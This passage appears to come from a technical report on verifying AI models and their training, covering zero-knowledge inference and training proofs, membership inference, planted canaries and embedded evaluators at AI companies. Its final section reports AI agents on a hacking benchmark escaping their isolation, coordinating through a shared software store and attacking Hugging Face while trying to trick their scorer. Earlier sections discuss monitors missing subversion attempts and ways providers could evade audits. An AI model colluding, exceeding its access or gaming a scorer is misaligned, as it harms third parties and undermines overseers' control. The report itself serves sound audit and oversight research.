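The auditor then checks that each activation $a_j$ on the path follows from the activations $a_i$ in the layer before it:

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function. Checking isolated numbers would be simpler, but many of those checks would pass even for the wrong model, because different models often produce nearly the same numbers in their early layers. A path always includes the late layers, where models differ most, and it ends at the input, which the auditor knows.

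Anchuri and colleagues tested whether the method could distinguish similar models by comparing Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 pieces of text. The average difference grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge traces for a false output using optimisation. In about 3.5 million path checks, the smallest remaining discrepancy was 0.373. These results are encouraging, but the forgery test used prompts of at most ten tokens, and a better attack may exist.

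The protocol is far faster than a full cryptographic proof. On the same computer and with the same 7-billion-parameter model, an earlier proof system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof. The protocol took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace, not counting the time to run the model, and a fraction of a millisecond to open an entry. Its evidence was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with zkLLM's 183 kB, but checking it took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds.

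This speed comes with a much weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. It covers a provider that runs a substitute model and commits to that model's real trace, if the two models give substantially different outputs. A provider that forges the trace could alter one number in a layer of width $N$, and a random path would pass through that number with probability $1/N$. For a layer of 8,192 numbers, the auditor would need about 24,500 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. Full protection for language models remains an open problem.

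The condition about different outputs is a particular problem for the manual. Versions of the model with and without knowledge of the manual might answer almost every other question alike, so spot checks on ordinary traffic could miss the swap once the auditor allows for rounding. The protocol also reveals thousands of real weights for each activation checked in a layer of width 8,192, so a developer that guards its weights would be reluctant to allow many checks.

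### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof of inference covers the whole computation and keeps the weights secret. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the statement as

$$C(x, w) = y$$

where $x$ is the public input, $y$ is the public output, and $w$ contains the secret values, including the weights. $C$ is an arithmetic circuit, a computation made entirely of additions and multiplications. The developer, acting as the prover, shows that it knows values $w$ that satisfy the equation. The statement also includes the commitment to the weights, so a different model's weights won't do.

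The prover first has to rewrite the model in whole numbers, because a proof needs exact arithmetic. The numbers wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. In Solberg's system, Sable, the prime is about 2.1 billion. Wrapping can make a false equation look true. If the prime were 7, 3 × 5 would equal 1. Solberg therefore limits every quantity in the model so that no equation can wrap.

Some functions, such as the exponentials in attention, are hard to express as additions and multiplications. For these, the prover uses a table that lists every allowed input with its correct output, and proves that each input-output pair in the computation appears in the table.

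Most of the remaining work consists of long sums, since each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check such a sum without adding up the terms. For example, suppose the prover claims that the values of $g(a,b) = 3a + 2b + ab$ add up to 11 over the four combinations in which $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds the terms for $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, leaves $a$ open, and sends the result, $s(a) = 7a + 2$. The verifier checks that $s(0) + s(1) = 2 + 9 = 11$.
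2. The verifier picks a random value for $a$, say 5, and calculates $s(5) = 37$. The prover sends $t(b) = g(5,b) = 7b + 15$, and the verifier checks that $t(0) + t(1) = 15 + 22 = 37$.
3. The verifier picks a random value for $b$, say 4, and calculates $t(4) = 43$. It then checks this against $g(5,4)$, which it gets by opening the prover's commitment.

A prover who claimed 12 would have to send a different line in the first step, such as $8a + 2$. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so they almost always differ at a random value of $a$. At $a = 5$ the false line gives 42 instead of the true value, 37, and the prover has to defend 42 in the next step. Sable draws these random values from about $2^{124}$ possibilities, so a false claim is extremely unlikely to pass by chance. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 67 million terms takes 26 rounds.

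In practice, the prover derives the "random" choices by hashing its earlier messages, so it has to fix those messages before it can compute the choices. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check later without contacting the prover.

### What proofs cost

Proving is slow because the prover has to account for every intermediate number. Solberg counts about 600 billion committed numbers and 700 billion table lookups for a 16,384-token text and a 32-billion-parameter model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, add that GPUs get much of their speed from circuits for low-precision AI arithmetic, which proof systems hardly used until recently.

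The table combines figures that Xia and colleagues collected with newer ones for Sable and for FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The systems differ in hardware, rounding and security settings, so small differences in their figures mean little.

| System | Model and parameters | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
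| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 0.39 s |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | Server processor | 0.68 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | Server processors | 0.34 to 0.47 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | Server processors | 0.69 to 0.94 s |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 0.019 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.023 s |
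| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which about 17 billion in use per token | One H100 GPU | 0.009 s |

Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token, though on a newer GPU. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* proposed splitting the computation among several parties as an alternative to full proofs. This was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method for a 7-billion-parameter model, but offered weaker guarantees. By November, the speed of full proofs had improved by more than that factor.

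They are still much slower than running the model. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times the normal computing time, and a cost of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as about 72 times per GPU, or about 94 times compared with a heavily loaded service. Each FlashProve proof is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to verify on 24 processor threads. The speed in the table also depends on batching. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the system proves 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests but only 17 for a single request.

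This overhead is manageable for an audit. If each of the 200 questions filled FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, the proofs would take about half an hour. The model in the example uses about four times as many parameters per token as Maverick, so a rough estimate for its proofs is two hours.

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the weights from the auditor, but they don't keep the auditor's questions secret from the developer, which has to run the model on them to make the proofs. The test of the manual should therefore still run in an enclave. Proofs are more useful afterwards, to show that public answers come from the weights the enclave tested, provided the enclave has confirmed that the commitment in the proofs belongs to the same file.

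Proving every public answer would require many times the developer's existing hardware, so sampling is useful here too. As Scaramuzza and colleagues describe it, the IMMACULATE scheme produces proofs for a random selection of requests and ties the rest to a chain of hashes. At FlashProve's overhead of 72 times, proving 1% of requests would add about 72% to the computing bill. Proving 300 requests a month would cost a large service almost nothing and would have a 95% chance of catching a model swap that affected 1% of requests. The auditor must again choose the requests after the service has answered them. Unlike with recomputation, the auditor doesn't need the weights or any allowance for rounding.

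Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs are the right tool for on-demand audits, where volume is low and both confidentiality and certainty matter.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers the whole-number version of a model, which can behave differently from the original. In a test on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 differed from the 16-bit model in its most likely token at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from its 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The developer has to serve the whole-number version, because otherwise some genuine answers would have no valid proof. The auditor should therefore test that version.

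Systems also differ in how much of an answer they prove. Solberg reports that, by default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely one after a given text. An optional setting covers every token in a stored reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and can't detect that someone has cut a reply short. In the example, an operator could cut the model off just before it stated the pump's pressure. Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops and how the model sampled each token. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits only models with public weights.

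The software that checks the proofs can also contain errors. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean as a reference. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the running code. The faster verifier agreed with the reference on every test proof, so an auditor could use the fast one for everyday checks and the slow one for disputed answers. Errors in the prover matter less for security, because a sound verifier rejects bad proofs.

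Schemes that prove a model's accuracy without revealing the model can certify the wrong claim even if their software is perfect. In an attack by Luck and colleagues, the provider trains its model with the audit data in mind. Most security definitions for these schemes cover only the fixed audit dataset, so a provider could give a valid proof that its model was over 99% accurate on that dataset when its accuracy on fresh samples was below 30%.

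Luck and colleagues propose stricter definitions and a protocol template that provably meets them. The developer in the example commits to its weights before seeing the questions, which prevents the attack. But the two sides would have to follow the same order for every new version of the model, and use new questions if anyone at the developer had seen the old ones.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets out what a proof would have to cover for a live commercial service, including the exact encoding of the request, hidden instructions from the provider, restrictions on the output format, stopping rules, tool calls, and the saved state of a multi-turn conversation. Any of these could change an answer even if the service used the audited weights.

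A provider may want to keep its instructions to the model secret, and a zero-knowledge proof can hide part of the input as well as the weights. But if the proof is valid whatever the hidden text says, the provider could use that text to give the model the pump's pressure, or to tell it never to mention the pressure. To prevent this, the developer could commit to a set of instructions that the auditor has approved, and each proof could show that the hidden text matches them.

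When the model uses tools, the proof can show that it processed a certain search result, but someone must also show where that result came from. Allen and colleagues call this separate property data integrity, and note that evidence of where data came from doesn't show that the data is true. If the service found the pump's pressure on a website, a proof could establish that the answer came from the audited weights plus that page. The developer's claim about the weights might then be true even though the service gave the manual's contents to anyone who asked.

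A proof applies only to the answer it accompanies. A developer could send proofs with most answers and secretly use another model for the rest, unless customers reject answers without proofs or can later demand a proof for any answer they have kept. Each model update also needs a new commitment. FlashProve's commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, so it adds little time per request. The auditor must also test the new weights, which takes longer.

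## Can a developer prove what a model was trained on?

The developer could also support its claim with training records instead of tests of the finished model. It would have to prove that the training data did not include the manual and that training on those data alone produced the committed weights. Such proofs exist for small models, and researchers propose checking samples of the training run for large ones.

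### From training data to knowledge

Even perfect proof of what a model was trained on would be only indirect evidence of what it knows. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer that removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model is still trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan writing about Harry Potter, so it learns about the character and predicts the text of the books better than it otherwise would. Similarly, a model that was never trained on the manual could learn the pump's pressure from a supplier's catalogue or an accident report.

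The pressure may not appear in any one document. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes how models can draw conclusions from evidence scattered across their training data. But *Connecting the Dots*, which reported the experiment with the unnamed city, found this ability unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures. A model might infer one setting this way, but it probably couldn't reconstruct the whole manual.

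Training records also can't show how much of a text the model retained, so the auditor still needs the 200 questions, whatever the developer proves about its data.

### ZkAudit: proving the training run

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, introduced ZkAudit, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to connect a model to its training data while keeping both secret. It works as follows:

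1. The developer commits to every training example and publishes the commitments.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which training uses the examples.
3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or from a public model. For each batch of examples, it proves that it calculated the model's output, the adjustment to each weight and the new weights correctly.
4. The developer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
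5. The auditor sends an audit function, $F(\text{data}, \text{weights})$, which could ask whether any training document resembles a certain text. The developer runs it in private, then publishes the answer with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

The largest model was MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters. Proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. For a small film recommender, proofs took 2 to 48 seconds per example. The proofs required whole-number arithmetic, which barely affected accuracy. On a set of flower photographs, for example, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 79.7%.

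The test closest to the manual example was a copyright audit, which compared features of each of 1,020 flower photographs with those of a rights holder's image to prove that none was similar. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that proving the training would cost at least another $282 for an image model within 1% of normal accuracy.

A similar search for the manual would be much larger. If the developer's 10 terabytes of text consisted of 5,000-character documents, searching all two billion at 10 cents each would cost $200 million. Newer proof systems would reduce that cost considerably. But the developer would see the manual, or features calculated from it, because it has to run the audit function. An enclave could do the search more cheaply and keep the manual secret, if both sides trusted the chip maker.

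ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against manipulated training data. Such manipulation matters here because Liu and colleagues built datasets that trained a model to recite a text the datasets did not contain. A developer could prove that it trained a model on such a dataset, and a search of the dataset for the text would find nothing.

Proving every step is also far too slow for a large model. Kaizen, another system from 2024, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for a network of 10.1 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, and the network is about 7,000 times smaller than the model in the example.

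### Proving less than the whole run

Proving only part of the training takes less computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers training that adjusts a small set of weights in an existing model. The proof fails if the developer skips an update, changes the settings or uses an example that the agreed data policy excludes. It hides the examples, but it does not show what the model had learned before this training began.

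In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor chooses a text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. The proof does not cover the training. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, so it is low when the model predicts the text well. For a text of 512 tokens, the estimated proving time was 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. These estimates are sums of timings for separate operations on artificial numbers, not timings of complete proofs for trained models.

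This proof would show only the committed model's loss on a passage of the manual, not what the model was trained on, although Liang and colleagues call it a proof of training. The auditor would still have to decide whether that loss means the model was trained on the passage. The developer would also see the passage.

### A design for the largest training runs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to check the pre-training of the largest models, the long first stage when a model learns from general text. Before the run, the developer writes a specification of one training step, including the architecture, the numerical precision, the order of additions and the random seed that shuffles the data. The developer then publishes a single hash that commits it to the specification, the dataset and the starting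 weights. The auditor never sees the specification.

During the training run, the developer's GPUs hash six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer at every step, and each step's record builds on the last. The auditor's devices hash the data passing between the machines. Without these devices, the developer could invent consistent records for a run that never happened.

The auditor commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only after the developer can no longer change the records. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the developer has to prove. The developer reruns those parts from saved weights and supplies the numbers for the proof.

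This design checks the GPU's own arithmetic, unlike proofs that cover a whole-number version of the model. It splits each number into a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, and verifies every multiplication, addition and rounding on those parts. Checking every entry in a table of results this way would take too much computation, so the auditor picks 4,605 entries at random. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$.

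Most of the figures for this design are estimates:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making training exactly repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight GPUs |
| Slowdown from hashing during the run | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimated; an early version added 1.6% to 3.3% |
| Total slowdown for a model of 405 billion parameters | About 2% to 10% | Estimated |
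| Proof of one complete training step at that size | About 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, or $14,000 | Estimated |
| About 10,600 checks of different sizes over a run | $326,000 | Estimated |
| Time until a working demonstration | About 36 months | Estimated |

The measured slowdown applies to one way of dividing a model among GPUs. Under another common method, exact repeatability reduced the speed of communication between GPUs by 64% to 89%, though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom software could recover most of the lost speed.

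Nobody has yet produced a proof of this kind for the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust the weights, even for a language model with a million parameters. ZkAudit proved backward passes for a larger image model, but in whole-number arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call proving the backward pass the riskiest part of their plan and say they would have to redesign the plan if this failed. Their design excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several sites.

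For the manual, the main weakness is that the auditor checks only samples. Suppose the developer secretly trains on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, and the auditor checks $Q$ randomly chosen inputs against the committed dataset. The chance of finding undeclared data is

$$1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

If the developer used ten times the declared data, an auditor would catch it 99% of the time with two checks. If it used 10% more, the auditor would need 49 checks for the same detection rate. But 100 copies of the manual would increase 10 terabytes of text by only six millionths, so $\alpha$ would be 1.000006 and the auditor would need about 770,000 checks.

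The developer could also put the manual in the committed dataset, since the auditor doesn't see the dataset either. Under the proposal, the developer can promise that a public classifier would flag no more than a certain share of the data, and the auditor can test this on a sample. By the $3/n$ rule, ruling out a share of six in a million would take 500,000 clean samples. Sampling can therefore show that the dataset isn't full of restricted manuals, but showing that it doesn't contain this one requires searching every document.

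Another gap is that the design doesn't yet prove where the starting weights came from. It commits the developer to those weights, but the developer could have already trained them on the manual.

### Checking fine-tuning in an enclave

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTune for a more limited problem. A client sends data to a company that fine-tunes its own secret model, and wants to know whether the company did the training as agreed.

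AFTune divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few training steps. The company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the client. After training, the client chooses some blocks at random. A secure enclave on the company's side recomputes them and compares the results, so the client never sees the weights. The enclave allows for small rounding differences, but in tests, the changes needed to plant harmful behaviour were orders of magnitude larger.

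Unlike the pre-training proposal, AFTune has undergone full tests on real models. It slowed training by 11% to 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 18% to 36% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Checking a block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. The saved numbers took up 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so storing them would be very expensive for a long training run.

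If the company tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checked ten, the chance of catching it would be

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Clients can catch more tampering by checking the blocks where they expect it. Jin and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the training examples were malicious, randomly checking 20% of all blocks would catch the tampering only 36% of the time. Checking half as many blocks would catch it 98% of the time if all of them were blocks that take in the training data. An auditor looking for a smuggled manual would also do better to focus on those blocks.

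But AFTune protects a client who supplied the data and knows what should be in it. In the example, the developer chose the data, so the auditor would also have to search the dataset for the manual. AFTune also treats the model's original weights as trusted, but the manual could already be in them.

### Testing for the manual from outside

An auditor with no training records can still try membership inference. The simplest method measures the loss on a text and concludes that the model trained on it if the loss is below a threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed a stronger version based on a likelihood ratio. For a measured loss $\ell$, this is

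$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained with the text})}{p(\ell \mid \text{trained without the text})}$$

Suppose that models trained with the manual have an average loss of 2.0 on it, models trained without it have an average of 2.4, and the losses in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the developer's model has a loss of 2.1, that result is 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the manual as if it did not. But 6.7% of models trained without the manual would have a loss at least this low, and that false-positive rate is too high for a serious accusation. Carlini and colleagues recommend judging such tests by how many training texts they identify when the false-positive rate is 0.1% or less, and found that most earlier tests did poorly by that standard.

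In practice, the auditor doesn't know the 2.4 or the 0.2. Measuring them would require training many copies of the developer's model without the manual, which would take the developer's data and an enormous budget. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) considers the more realistic case of an auditor who has one finished model and can't train others.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual substitutes for retraining are unsound. An auditor could compare the manual with texts written after the model's training ended, but the model may predict those less well simply because they mention newer things. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem, but works only for texts from that short period, and published cut-off dates aren't always accurate. An auditor could instead compare the manual with its unpublished drafts. But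 once the final version is public, other people quote and discuss it, so a model can predict it better than the drafts even if it wasn't trained on the manual itself.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that these tests also often mistake examples that closely resemble training data for the training data itself. A model trained only on a public manual for an older version of the pump could therefore appear to have been trained on the restricted one.

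### Planting a random string

The auditor can avoid retraining by planting a random string in the text in advance. Suppose the auditor generates 1,000 random strings of equal length, picks one at random, and adds it to every copy of the manual before anyone could collect the manual as training data. The auditor keeps the other 999 secret. Later, the auditor measures the loss of the developer's model on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest loss to highest.

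If the model never saw the planted string, its ranking can't depend on which string the auditor picked. Each string had the same chance of selection, so the planted one comes first with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. A first place therefore gives $p = 0.001$. In general, if the auditor accepts any of the top $k$ places among $N$ strings as evidence, the false-positive rate is at most

$$\frac{k}{N}$$

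*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) describes a related measure called exposure, $\log_2 N - \log_2(\text{rank})$. A canary ranked first among 1,000 candidates has an exposure of about 10 bits.

This calculation assumes that the auditor picks the string at random. The auditor should also commit to the choice and the full list before the test, so that nobody can suspect it of choosing the string after seeing the results. The string must be meaningless, because people might repeat an interesting phrase elsewhere. If the auditor tests 50 models that weren't trained on the data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 5%.

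The test can show that the string reached the training data, but not that the manual stayed out. A model may not memorize a string that appeared only a few times, and a developer's filters may delete strings that look like gibberish. The test also doesn't cover copies of the manual that were already in circulation. Unlike the 200 questions, random strings in the developer's log reveal nothing about the pump. But once the developer has the list, it can remove those strings from future training data, so the auditor needs a new set for the next edition.

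Zhang and colleagues also endorse watermarks, which slightly change the word choice throughout a text in a pattern that a model can pick up. A watermark can be detected when it covers as little as 5% of the training text. One copy of the manual would make up about 0.000006% of the developer's data, so a watermark in it would probably leave no measurable trace.

### How the contents could still get in

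Suppose the developer proves that a search of its whole dataset found no match for the manual. The result depends on what counts as a match. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of GPT-4 looked for shared strings of 50 characters when they checked for test questions in the training data, and those of Llama 3 looked for shared runs of eight tokens. Either rule would probably find an exact copy of the manual, but other versions could get past them:

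| How the contents got in | Search for matching text | Planted string |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Finds it | May detect it |
| Paraphrase | Probably misses it | Probably lost in rewriting |
| Translation | Misses it | May survive if the translator copied it |
| Training run that the developer didn't declare | Misses it, because the text isn't in the declared data | May detect it |
| Text written by another model that had read the manual | Probably misses it | Probably lost |

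A search by meaning could find paraphrases and translations, much as ZkAudit compared the features of images instead of their exact pixels. The auditor would have to choose how similar two texts must be to count as a match. A loose rule would flag public manuals for similar pumps, while a strict one would miss a summary that gave only the pressure settings. The auditor could set the rule by testing it on paraphrases and translations of other manuals, and should do this before seeing the developer's results.

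Searching the declared data cannot reveal undeclared training. If the developer fine-tuned the finished model on the manual, the new weights would not match the commitment at the end of the proven run. A complete proof of training would expose the change, provided the run started from random weights or a model that the auditor had already checked. A proof based on samples could miss a few extra steps in the middle of the run.

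Even a complete proof would not reveal an undeclared run that trained a separate model. The developer could train that model on the manual, have it write thousands of questions and answers about pumps, and add these to the declared dataset. The record of the main model's training would then be accurate, but the manual would appear nowhere in the data. To rule this out, the auditor would need to know which models had written any of the training text and what those models had trained on. The developer could label the text as human writing, so the auditor would also need some way to detect undeclared computing.

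## Can a trusted inspector look and report only the verdict?

If the developer in the example had secretly trained a second model on the manual, some of its employees would know. An inspector working in the company's offices could ask them, then compare their answers with internal documents and records of computer use. Neither a sealed test nor a proof about declared training data can do this. The inspector would see secret material and publish only a conclusion, so everyone else would have to trust both the inspector's judgement and honesty.

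### Evaluators inside the companies

Two leading developers agreed to such arrangements in late 2026. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members use company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

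Anthropic says it keeps some evidence private because malicious actors could use part of it and because other parts, such as details of computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. The company therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about risk.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

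| Evaluator | What it may see | Particular terms on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depend on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected released and unreleased models, snapshots from training, training data, monitoring records, researchers | OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable; information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
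| METR at OpenAI | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety documents | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

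Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff. The evaluators can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

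Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

Suppose that during an inspection about the manual, an employee told the inspector that an internal model had read it and written training text for the public model. Under Apollo's terms, the inspector could publish this only if the company confirmed it or the inspector found separate proof, but could say that the company had declined to confirm something. Under Transluce's terms, the inspector couldn't publish any results about the internal model, although the board committee would see them.

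### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic shows how much a company can withhold while the inspector can still state a verdict. METR was investigating how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

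METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One benchmark index gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

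METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They published a table of the evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check METR's judgement where it probably mattered most.

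A committee of the British Parliament has asked to see the full report. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK office, refused in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title, arguing that commercial sensitivity justifies withholding the material from the public but not from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asking for a copy by 11 December. Such a committee could act as a second reader of the evidence, as the cleared reviewer would in a dispute about the manual.

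Even with heavy redactions, an inspector can tell the public whether a company's summary is fair. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and a statement that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Readers with only the public version could not compare the two, but METR had read both and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

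### Access and specific claims

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for employee-equivalent access. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and some of the most serious risks could arise in that period. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

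The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair objection to treating access as the goal. In Goyal and colleagues' simulated audits, deeper access greatly improved some measurements and barely affected others. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Evaluators can make their access more useful by assessing specific claims. They write down a statement about the model, decide what evidence would support or refute it, and then ask for that evidence. Apollo Research will assess four claims at OpenAI:

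1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not lead models to attempt subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The claims depend on one another. If the fourth is false, a clean monitoring record is weak evidence for the third, because the monitors might have missed an attempt. An evaluator who assessed only the third claim could therefore reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

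METR (2026) found a problem of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the claim. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Someone told only the verdict, "low risk", would not have learned that the company's argument did not support it.

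For the manual, the inspector could divide the developer's statement in the same way:

| Claim | Evidence the inspector could request |
|---|---|
| The declared training data contain neither the manual nor text based on it | A search of the data, and records of which models wrote any of it |
| Nobody trained the model outside the declared run | Computing records and interviews |
| The committed weights don't store the manual's contents | The 200 questions, with activation measurements and further training |
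| The public service uses only those weights | Deployment records, or proofs for a sample of answers |

The inspector could then publish a separate verdict on each claim. If the developer refused to share the computing records, the second verdict would be "not established", but the other three could still be valid.

### Six days investigating the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, some of the AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate, which tested how much outsiders can learn on a short visit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes six days on site and gives preliminary answers to seven agreed questions.

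The investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate through a shared software store, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received unintentionally impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. The investigators think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

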